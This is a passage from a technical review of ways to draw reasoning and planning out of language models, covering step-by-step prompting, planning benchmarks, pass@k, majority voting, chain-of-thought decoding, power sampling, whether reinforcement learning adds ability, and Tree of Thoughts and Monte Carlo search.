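| The problem alone | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Examples with the state at every move | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples of a general Blocksworld method | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Examples of stacking from the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Kojima's sentence, which had worked so well for coins, had almost no effect here. Examples that recorded the state in the format of the Blocksworld table above, and also explained why each move was legal, did not help much either and made two of the three models worse. Keeping the same example problems but changing the reasoning to a general method, which is to unstack everything and rebuild, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 6.9% to 51.3%, so GPT-4 had lacked the strategy rather than a record of the state.

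The researchers supplied that strategy, but GPT-4 may have already learned it in training, since it is a standard way to solve Blocksworld. The experiment can't show whether the examples taught GPT-4 the strategy or only prompted GPT-4 to use it.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves only when the examples closely match the problem. This fits the contrast between the first three rows and the last two, but it is slightly overstated for the general method, which gave GPT-4 most of the same benefit and worked better than the narrow examples for Claude 3 Opus. Their finding about size is better supported, because accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the procedure stayed the same.

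Stechly and colleagues argue that small errors adding up do not explain such failures. Their evidence comes from another task, simplifying expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different calculations can occur, and all the models they tested got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on longer expressions. They take this to mean that it had not learned the procedure from the examples.

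This rules out errors in the arithmetic, but each step also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly. In the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models that were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding them made mistakes when they had to do both. Errors also seem to accumulate in the coin task. GPT-4-Turbo was perfect up to four flips, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 flips, as would be expected if it made a mistake about once in 300 flips.

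### What a direct answer contains

Any claim that prompting elicits reasoning depends on a comparison with direct answers, but a model asked for a direct answer may reason anyway. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons.

They tested 36 models, mostly on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered every question under three conditions. In the first, the prompt included Kojima's sentence. In the requested baseline, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

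The 29 smaller open-weight models ran past 16 tokens on 43% of the requested answers in both sets of maths problems, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Under a stricter instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the school maths answers were still long. Length alone does not prove reasoning. A language model that checked a sample against a written rubric found a real step towards the solution in about two thirds of the long maths answers and at most 1% of the short ones.

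The most accurate of the 36 was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. It had given long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% had anything to gain, and the expected improvement is

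(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

which is close to the 2.7 that they measured.

The prompt made a difference of only 2.7 points because Qwen4-Max did most of its reasoning without being asked to, whereas having room to write made a difference of up to 16.0 points. A reader who saw only the smaller figure might conclude that written reasoning is nearly useless to a strong model, or that the model had no further ability to elicit, while one who saw only the larger might credit the prompt with reasoning the model would have done anyway.

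The choice of baseline also reversed which model gained more in about one pair of models in five, and it affected whether larger models appeared to benefit more from a chain of thought. Of eight model series with several sizes each, larger models benefited more on MATH-500 in seven series with the requested baseline and in four with the forced baseline.

Five examples that showed only answers cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 44% to 4%. They lowered accuracy by 5.7 points compared with requesting answers without examples, but raised it by 2.9 points in the forced condition, where the model did no reasoning. In studies that compare examples with and without reasoning, the answer-only examples may therefore suppress reasoning in the baseline.

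The forced baseline is also imperfect, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb how it answers, so some of the 16.0 points may be an artefact. Neither figure shows whether the written steps drew out a known solution or computed a new one. Ariel and colleagues also did not test planning, where forcing a direct answer would be harder because the plan alone can run to hundreds of tokens.

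### Planning with built-in reasoning

Planning results changed when reasoning models arrived. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 360 new PDDL tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. The table shows how many tasks each system solved with ordinary names and with random strings replacing those names.

| System | Ordinary names | Obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
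| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Replacing the names with random strings makes no difference to a conventional planner, which never uses their meaning, but DeepSeek-R1 solved about 40% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised three domains besides Blocksworld despite the random strings. It never recognised the remaining four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks across them, a drop no larger than in the domains it recognised, so recall of familiar domains can't account for most of its success.

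The totals combine very different results across domains. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks with ordinary names, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where several vehicles divide up scientific work, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models did especially well where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. This is more consistent with a model carrying out a learned routine than with one searching widely.

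In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often showed it moving all the blocks to the table and building the goal from there, the same general method that Stechly and colleagues had to demonstrate to GPT-4 in 2024. A model that now uses this method without being shown it has evidently learned it in training, and the chain of thought lets the model apply it to a particular problem. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Plans of that length may have become possible because reasoning models can keep going much longer without a mistake, as they did in the running-sum results.

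Planning with reasoning models takes far more computing than conventional planning. The conventional planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when the names were obscured, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

The rise from 20 tasks solved by GPT-4.1 to 205 by GPT-5 may not be due to chain of thought alone. The prompt told every model to provide only the plan, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 were tested under conditions similar to Ariel and colleagues' requested baseline, while the reasoning models could think at length before writing the plan. The newer models were also trained differently, including with reinforcement learning on problems that require reasoning, which may have taught them new procedures as well as the habit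 of writing them out. Corrêa and colleagues think this training is the likely cause of GPT-5's improvement, but their experiment does not separate its effect from that of the extra computation at inference.

Separating the effect of written reasoning from that of the weights would require testing the same weights with and without reasoning. A researcher would have to ask GPT-4.1 to work through the problem and make GPT-5 act without reasoning first. The GPT-5 test is hard to arrange because, as Ariel and colleagues report, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. An outside researcher would have to force the plan by writing the start of the model's reply, where the interface allows it.

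## Sampling many answers from the same model

A language model that samples its tokens at random can write a different answer each time, so a plan missing from one answer may appear in another. Drawing many answers from the same model shows more of what it can write and gives a wrapper several answers to choose from.

### What pass@k measures

If each sampled answer is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k is correct is

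pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that writes a correct plan 5% of the time fails all 64 attempts with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%.

Researchers don't know p and have to estimate pass@k from a finite sample. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard estimator. They draw n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

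pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If two of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain neither, which gives a pass@5 of 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

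A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k across its problems, and two models with the same average accuracy can have different pass@k. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@64 of 96%. A model that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others has the same average accuracy, but its pass@64 is 5%.

In the first case, each set of 64 answers contains about three correct plans, so a random pick would still be right only 5% of the time. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can produce and sets an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that selects one of the k answers. Reaching that limit takes something like a sound verifier, which adds information of its own.

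At very large k, even the claim that the model can produce a correct answer means little. Yue and colleagues note that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. On some benchmarks, lucky guesses matter at much smaller k. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Guessing is much less likely to produce a program that passes a set of tests, or a long plan in which every action is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

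### Majority voting over complete answers

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, selects an answer without a checker. It samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Each vote is for a complete answer, rather than for a single move as in MAKER. The method works when different correct chains reach the same answer and the wrong answers vary. For example, if each chain has a 40% chance of reaching the right number and a 10% chance of reaching each of six wrong ones, a vote over many chains is almost always right.

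The vote uses only the model's own answers. When it helps, the right answer was already the model's most likely final answer, even though individual chains of reasoning often missed it. The chains also add computation, so this shows that the model could reliably work out the answer, but not necessarily that it had the answer before it began reasoning.

As with votes on single moves, majority voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) gives an example from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model of 2023. Kylar wants 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The correct total is $64, but four of the five answers printed in the paper are $60. Pass@k would count this problem as solved, while a majority vote over these answers would get it wrong.

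Voting is also harder to apply to plans, because two correct Blocksworld plans can move the same blocks in a different order, and a vote that compares complete plans would count them as different answers.

### Branching on the first token

PaLM-2 Large got Kylar's total wrong because it answered at once. Only one of the printed answers worked through the prices, and it was the one that reached $64. Wang and Zhou designed chain-of-thought decoding to find such answers without asking the model to reason. The method takes the ten most likely first tokens and continues from each one, always choosing the most likely next token after that. It then measures how confident the model was when it wrote the final answer:

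confidence = average over the answer's tokens of (probability of the top token − probability of the second)

The simplest version returns the answer with the highest confidence. A more stable version adds up the confidence of all paths that reach the same answer. In Kylar's case, the path ending in 64 scored 0.994, and no path ending in 60 scored above 0.058.

Wang and Zhou compared ways to choose among the ten paths. The tests were the first 100 problems of the school maths benchmark GSM8K and questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. The table gives PaLM-2 Large's accuracy in percent.

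| Method | School maths | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at every step | 44 | 57 |
| Most probable of ten paths | 37 | 55 |
| Most probable, adjusted for length | 51 | 57 |
| Path with the most confident answer | 72 | 95 |

The birth-year question is a clear example of elicitation. The model could recall that Nicolas Cage was born in 1964 and could tell that 1964 is even, but it usually answered before writing the year down. It had no examples or instructions for solving the problem.

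Ordinary sampling finds few of these paths because the model nearly always starts with a direct answer. On the full GSM8K test, a vote over ten samples raised PaLM-2 Large's score from 34.8% to 40.6%, while chain-of-thought decoding raised it to 63.2%. A version of the model trained to follow instructions, with many worked solutions in its training data, scored 67.8%. Chain-of-thought decoding therefore achieved much of the same improvement with the original weights.

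The method helps less when a model has no natural chain of thought to find. Wang and Zhou found fewer of these chains on complex artificial tasks. They think worked examples teach the model how to solve such tasks, rather than bringing out an ability it already has. Ariel and colleagues found that current chat models often reason without being asked, so the method probably has less to recover from them too.

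Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *GCoT-Decoding* to questions whose answers have no fixed form. They noticed that neighbouring first tokens often lead to nearly identical mistakes, so they spread out the ten starting points, using the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on along the Fibonacci sequence, up to the 89th. If the model's confidence dips below 0.2 along a path, the extended method goes back to just before the first dip and tries two alternatives. It gives longer reasoning extra weight, groups answers that mean roughly the same thing, and returns an answer from the group with the most total confidence.

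Luo and colleagues report significant gains on free-form questions. On questions with fixed answers, their method beat the original on all three benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, for example by 41.7% to 36.3% on GSM8K. But the wider search does not reliably find better reasoning. With the older Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the method did worse in five of six comparisons, and Gemma-7B fell from 43.8% to 22.8% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems.

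### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, change the probability of the whole answer instead of forcing a different start. Power sampling draws each answer with probability proportional to

p(answer)^α

where p(answer) is the probability that the model gives to the complete text and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, the value they settled on, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

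This differs from lowering the temperature, a standard setting that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can open a plan in two ways. Opening A has one continuation, and the complete plan has probability 0.44. Opening B has two continuations, giving two plans with probability 0.28 each. The model prefers B, by 0.56 to 0.44. With α = 2, low temperature squares these two totals and picks B 62% of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete plan before adding them up:

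- A: 0.44² = 0.194
- B: 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157

It picks A 55% of the time. The example is adapted from Karan and Du, who call the effect an implicit bias towards planning, because the choice of a token depends on what can follow it.

Power sampling helps only if more likely text is also more likely to be correct. Because it only amplifies existing differences in probability, a path-star model that gives each of five arms a probability of 0.2 would still give each arm 0.2 after power sampling, whatever the value of α.

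Computing the new probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain method that starts from a draft and repeatedly proposes changes:

1. Extend the answer by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far and rewrite the text from there to the end of the block.
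3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, R), and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the answer is complete.

The acceptance ratio is

R = (p(new)^α × q(old)) / (p(old)^α × q(new))

where q is the probability that rewriting from the chosen position produces a given version. The q terms correct for versions that the rewriting step proposes especially often. If the rewrites came from the model at its ordinary temperature, R would reduce to (p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1). With α = 4, the algorithm would then accept a version half as likely as the old one an eighth of the time. Accepting some less likely versions helps it escape from a draft that no single rewrite improves.

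With enough repetitions, the results follow the power distribution. The number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text, though in practice accuracy stopped rising after about ten rewrites per block. Karan and Du estimate that on MATH500, a set of competition problems where answers averaged 679 tokens, the method generated 8.84 times as many tokens as a single answer. This multiple grows with length, which is a serious drawback for long plans. With the same settings, a 3,072-token answer would take about 40 times as many tokens as generating a single answer of that length.

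They compared the method with reinforcement learning on competition maths. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
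| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On the maths problems, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25.2 points, most of the gain that reinforcement learning produced. Low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of those points, which leaves 5.8 for the part of power sampling that takes account of later text. Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, means little because training on maths had made that model worse at programming.

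Several faster versions appeared in 2026. The one in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and took 0.36 minutes per prompt, compared with 4.1 for the Markov chain. When the same study applied the original method to a model already trained with reinforcement learning, scores on three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. One would expect small gains if that training had already sharpened the model's preferences.

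*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the Markov chain but concentrates it on passages where the model was uncertain. Its sampler skips blocks in which the model was sure of every token, starts most rewrites just before an uncertain token, and compares five rewrites at a time. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the paper's own implementation of the original sampler. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% on MATH500, but this was the best of four settings tried on that same benchmark. Over eight repeated runs, it still scored higher than the original on MATH500 and about the same on the other two benchmarks.

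It is less clear that the fast samplers draw from the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to match that distribution directly. On one MATH500 problem, this model's answers became more likely under the original model as α rose, as they should, but answers from low-temperature sampling and from a parallel method called Power-SMC did not. A sampler can therefore raise accuracy without drawing exactly from the power distribution.

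### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If sampling can nearly match a trained model, the training may mostly have made existing answers likelier. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model samples a group of answers to each problem, a program marks the final results, and an update makes the right answers more probable. A common algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against its group:

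advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are zero, which makes every advantage zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Ordinary training of this kind can therefore only start from solutions the model already produces occasionally.

Yue and colleagues tested the limits of such training by comparing models before and after it at large k. In maths, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Qwen2.5-7B showed this pattern on new problems from Omni-MATH, a harder maths collection, and on MATH500.

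| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Longer training made the model more reliable but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. The exception was at 150 steps on MATH500, where the trained model was slightly ahead of its base model. The trained model could solve 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and the base model could solve those 19 and four more.

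Lucky guesses could explain much of an AIME score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. After removing problems that the base model could guess, they found a valid chain of thought for five of six, excluding one unclear case. On GSM8K, they found one for 24 of 25. To check that pass@k could detect a real expansion in the problems a model can solve, they also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. It scored well above its base model at every k.

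*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples. It was close to solving them reliably, with 23.5% of single samples correct and a pass@8 of 78%. The result covers a small model on school maths and doesn't rule out that training adds new ability on problems the model is initially further from solving.

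In a related model, Du, Tang and colleagues found that short training mostly strengthened internal features linked to formatting, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a final answer. Adding those features to the untrained model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% under a grader that required the right format, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less under a grader that ignored format. A further 2,000 training steps improved the reasoning, raising accuracy when format was ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%.

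Formatting, prompts and sampling settings may also account for a good part of the gains reported in other studies. For the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du report a single-attempt accuracy of 49.8%, Yue and colleagues 34.5%, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 17.7%. A lower starting score makes the benefit of training appear larger.

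### Training that did add ability

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built problems that a base model would be very unlikely to have seen. In their Manufactoria puzzles, the model has to write a program, in a language they invented, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each (pass@128), and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve it because every attempt scored zero.

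They got past this by training in two stages. The first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Progress soon stalled with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct, but that was enough to start the second stage, which rewarded only fully correct programs. Accuracy then barely changed for about 450 steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only strengthen abilities a model already has. The model may have known useful fragments beforehand, but it could not combine them within any sampling budget the researchers tried. The test cases also indicated which failed programs were closer to working, which a simple pass-or-fail result would have hidden. However, the recipe's first stage never produced a complete solution on a harder family of Manufactoria problems.

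Cai and colleagues addressed the same problem in maths with a curriculum. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 answers per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They trained the model on a few solutions from a teacher to problems just within and just beyond that limit, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The original models had failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. After training, 350 problems were unsolved in total, so the models must have lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before.

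The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so the improvement does not show what reinforcement learning can do by itself. Some starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained for long reasoning, solved 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. A tight length limit or a strict answer format could explain the low score. If so, some problems may have become solvable only because the model learned to finish its answers within the limit or in the required format.

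The two sides of the dispute mostly tested different kinds of training. When a model sometimes solves a problem and the only feedback is whether each answer is right or wrong, training mainly makes its existing solutions more likely. Partial credit and teacher solutions can help it find new solutions because they provide guidance even on problems where every attempt fails.

### When a rare correct plan was already learned

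A correct plan among 64 samples is weak evidence that the model had learned the plan and failed to carry it out. Three imaginary models illustrate why. The first has to take 298 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. The second takes ten steps and gets each right 74% of the time. The third makes one blind choice among 20 routes and then follows the route perfectly. All three succeed about 5% of the time. Suppose each wrong step in the first two models has a single alternative and no mistake can be repaired. Power sampling with α = 4 would then separate the three:

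| Model | One sample | pass@64 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 steps at 99% | 5% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 10 steps at 74% | 5% | 96% | 86% |
| 1 choice among 20 | 5% | 96% | 5% |

The first model clearly has an execution failure, because it prefers the right action at every step and fails only because of random slips. In this simple case, low temperature would work as well as power sampling. The third model has no preference for the right route, so only a checker could identify that route. Pass@64 is the same for all three models, so it doesn't distinguish a learned plan from a guess. A gain from sharpening shows that the model already favoured the correct plan. If sharpening doesn't help, the result is harder to interpret, since a model may be confidently wrong at one step and right at all the others.

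The 29 problems studied by Du, Tang and colleagues don't fit the first pattern. The untrained model got all of them wrong even when it always chose the most likely token, which rules out random slips. It could produce the solutions, but their tokens were not the most likely at every step, and training changed those probabilities. Calling these solutions learned but unexecuted would stretch Bachmann and Nagarajan's idea, which requires the model to predict each next step well given the correct earlier ones.

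For the Manufactoria family of puzzles, sampling 128 programs produced no correct program for a wrapper to select. The model learned to solve these puzzles only when further training rewarded partly working programs, so its success is not evidence that the original weights held a hidden solution.

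## Tree and graph search over partial plans

Sampling complete answers is wasteful when a mistake comes early, because each new answer starts from the beginning and may repeat it. Tree search avoids this by comparing unfinished plans.

### A first step that leads nowhere

In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player might begin with 4 + 9 = 13. The sum is correct and the move is legal, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. If the last move uses a 13, the result of combining 10 with the other 13 has to be 11, 37, −11, 312, 24/13 or 13/24, but it can only be 23, 3, −3, 130, 10/13 or 13/10. If the last move uses the 10, the result of combining the two 13s has to be 14, 34, −14, 240, 2.4 or 5/12, but it can only be 26, 0, 169 or 1.

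A chain of thought that starts this way can fail even if every later calculation is correct. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Thoughts* that around 60% of GPT-4's chains on hard Game of 24 puzzles had already failed after the first equation, so one early choice decided the outcome, as it does on the path-star task.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, measured how often this happens and whether models recover. Their agents answered questions by following links through a database of facts, and each question came with a section of the database guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. They kept the model and scoring fixed and changed only how the agent chose its next link. The single-step agent took the link with the highest score. Beam search kept several of the highest-scoring partial routes. Lookahead followed each candidate further before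 choosing, and FLARE, their own method, did this more thoroughly with Monte Carlo tree search. They also built traps, first links that score well but lead to poor parts of the database.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that began with a trap | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of the first mistake | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Runs that recovered from it | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

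Beam search fell into traps more often than the single-step agent, so keeping more routes helps little when the scores are misleading. All the strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first link, and all failed when they forced a trap. Most of the benefit of lookahead therefore came from the first decision.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a beam of any fixed width can discard the best route at the first step. This happens when enough worthless first steps outscore the good one to fill the beam. In some environments where every method that chooses step by step gets no reward, looking one step ahead finds the best route. These are worst-case results for scores that don't account for later steps, and one-step lookahead would also fail if the reward were further away.

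Reasoning models can write out the consequences of several options before committing to one, so the FLARE paper goes too far in treating chain-of-thought reasoning in general as a step-by-step greedy choice. Its own results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, also suggest that this claim is too strong. FLARE succeeded on 77.8% of tasks, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded on 77.4% without any external search.

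### The Tree of Thoughts algorithm

A Tree of Thoughts search requires four design decisions. The first is what counts as one step, or "thought". A thought has to be small enough for the model to suggest varied alternatives and large enough for it to judge. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues defined a thought as one equation and the numbers left after it.

The second decision is how to get candidates. The program can sample the model several times, which suits long thoughts such as a paragraph. For short thoughts, it can avoid duplicates by asking for a list of different steps in one reply. The third decision is how to rate the resulting states. In the Game of 24, the model rates each set of remaining numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". For tasks that are hard to score, such as writing a coherent passage, the model compares the candidates and votes.

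The last decision is the order of search. Breadth-first search extends every surviving partial plan by one step, then keeps the best b of the results. Depth-first search follows the most promising plan until it is complete or its rating falls too low, then goes back one step and tries the next option.

There are 36 possible first moves on 4, 9, 10 and 13, because the numbers form six pairs and each pair has a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. Suppose the model proposes two of these moves.

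| Step | Equation | Numbers left | Rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | keep |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | drop |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure | keep |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | | finished |

The answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). The prompt encourages the model to rate 4, 4 and 10 by trying a few combinations, and it may find that (10 − 4) × 4 is 24. This completes the solution, so the rating includes a small search.

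In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard puzzles. It solved 7.3% when answering directly, 4.0% with a chain of thought, and 9.0% with a majority vote over 100 chains. With Tree of Thoughts, it solved 74% when it kept five partial plans at each step and 45% when it kept only one, which left no alternative to return to. More than half of the improvement therefore came from proposing and rating steps before committing to one, and the rest came from keeping several partial plans at each step.

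With five branches, the procedure needs one request for proposals at the first step and five at each of the next two, or 11 in all. If each request returned eight candidates, the model would also have to rate 88 states three times each, for a total of 264 ratings. Yao and colleagues report a total of about 5,500 generated tokens per puzzle.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts judges an unfinished plan mainly by inspecting it. Monte Carlo tree search completes the plan, or at least continues it for several steps, and judges the result. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used a version that repeats five operations:

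1. Select a promising partial plan.
2. Ask the model for possible next steps.
3. Have the model complete the plan from each of them.
4. Score the completed plans.
5. Pass the scores back to the earlier steps that led to them.

The selection rule has to balance steps that have scored well against steps that the search has hardly tried. FLARE picks the step with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / (n + 1))

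where Q summarises the scores of simulated routes through that step, N is the number of visits to the current state, n is the number of times the search has tried the step, and c sets the weight given to exploration. It is close to the UCB rule for pressing buttons described earlier. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a state 18 times. A step with Q = 0.6 after 15 tries gets 1.03, and one with Q = 0.4 after three tries gets 1.25. The search therefore tries the second step next, despite its lower score so far. Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts never returns to a branch it has dropped.

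FLARE simulates three steps ahead by default, and a language model scores the simulated routes by comparing them. FLARE then takes only the first step of the best route and searches again from the new position. On ALFWorld, a Monte Carlo search that committed to its whole plan succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, about four percentage points less than FLARE.

In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider Monte Carlo methods more robust on long tasks where intermediate states are misleading or only the end result gives a clear signal. They favour Tree of Thoughts when time is short or the ratings are well calibrated.

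### Merging partial results

In a tree, every partial plan extends exactly one earlier plan, so two good halves on different branches can't be combined. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction with a program that can merge several partial results into one and send a result back to the model for improvement. Sorting suits this method because a long list can be split into short ones that the model sorts separately and then merges. Besta and colleagues report 62% better sorting quality than Tree of Thoughts at over 31% lower cost.

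Merging works well for sorting because the parts don't interfere, but the parts of a plan often do. In the three-block problem from the start of this report, the separate plans for "A on B" and "B on C" fit together in only one order. Someone has to know which parts are independent and how to join them. According to the review *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), the method needs a deep understanding of the subject and careful prompt design. Splitting and merging is also a standard sorting algorithm, so part of the gain on that task may come from the algorithm.

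### Good proposals and accurate ratings

Search can succeed only if a good step is among the proposals and the rating keeps it. Suppose there is one good route of d steps, each good step appears among the proposals with probability g, the rating keeps it with probability r, and the search never backtracks. The chance of success is then

(g × r)^d

With both probabilities at 95%, a three-step search succeeds 74% of the time and a 20-step search only 13%, because errors compound in the choice of branches too. Backtracking and having several good routes both reduce this effect.

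Yao and colleagues compared the effects of proposing and rating steps by assigning the two tasks to different models. On the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 solved 19% of puzzles when it did both. The success rate was 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed steps and GPT-4 rated them, and 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 rated. Better proposals helped much more than better ratings, so the search with GPT-3.5 was limited mainly by a lack of good steps to choose from.

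Ratings mattered more in their crossword experiment, where depth-first search solved four of 20 small puzzles. It would have solved seven if it had always output the best grid it had visited, so the program sometimes found the answer but output a different grid. GPT-4 also rejected correct grids that contained rare words, such as the obsolete "agend", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". When the researchers stopped the program from dropping branches, it found four complete solutions, three of them to puzzles the normal search had not solved within its limit of 100 steps. But it output the wrong grid for three of the four, so it got only one puzzle right.

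### How accurate the rating has to be

Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the rating by computing a score from the true answer and randomly inverting it at a chosen rate. CodeLlama-13B wrote SQL database queries or short Python programs for school maths problems. The researchers compared tree search with reranking, a much simpler method that samples a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest rating. They also tested repeated correction of a complete program.

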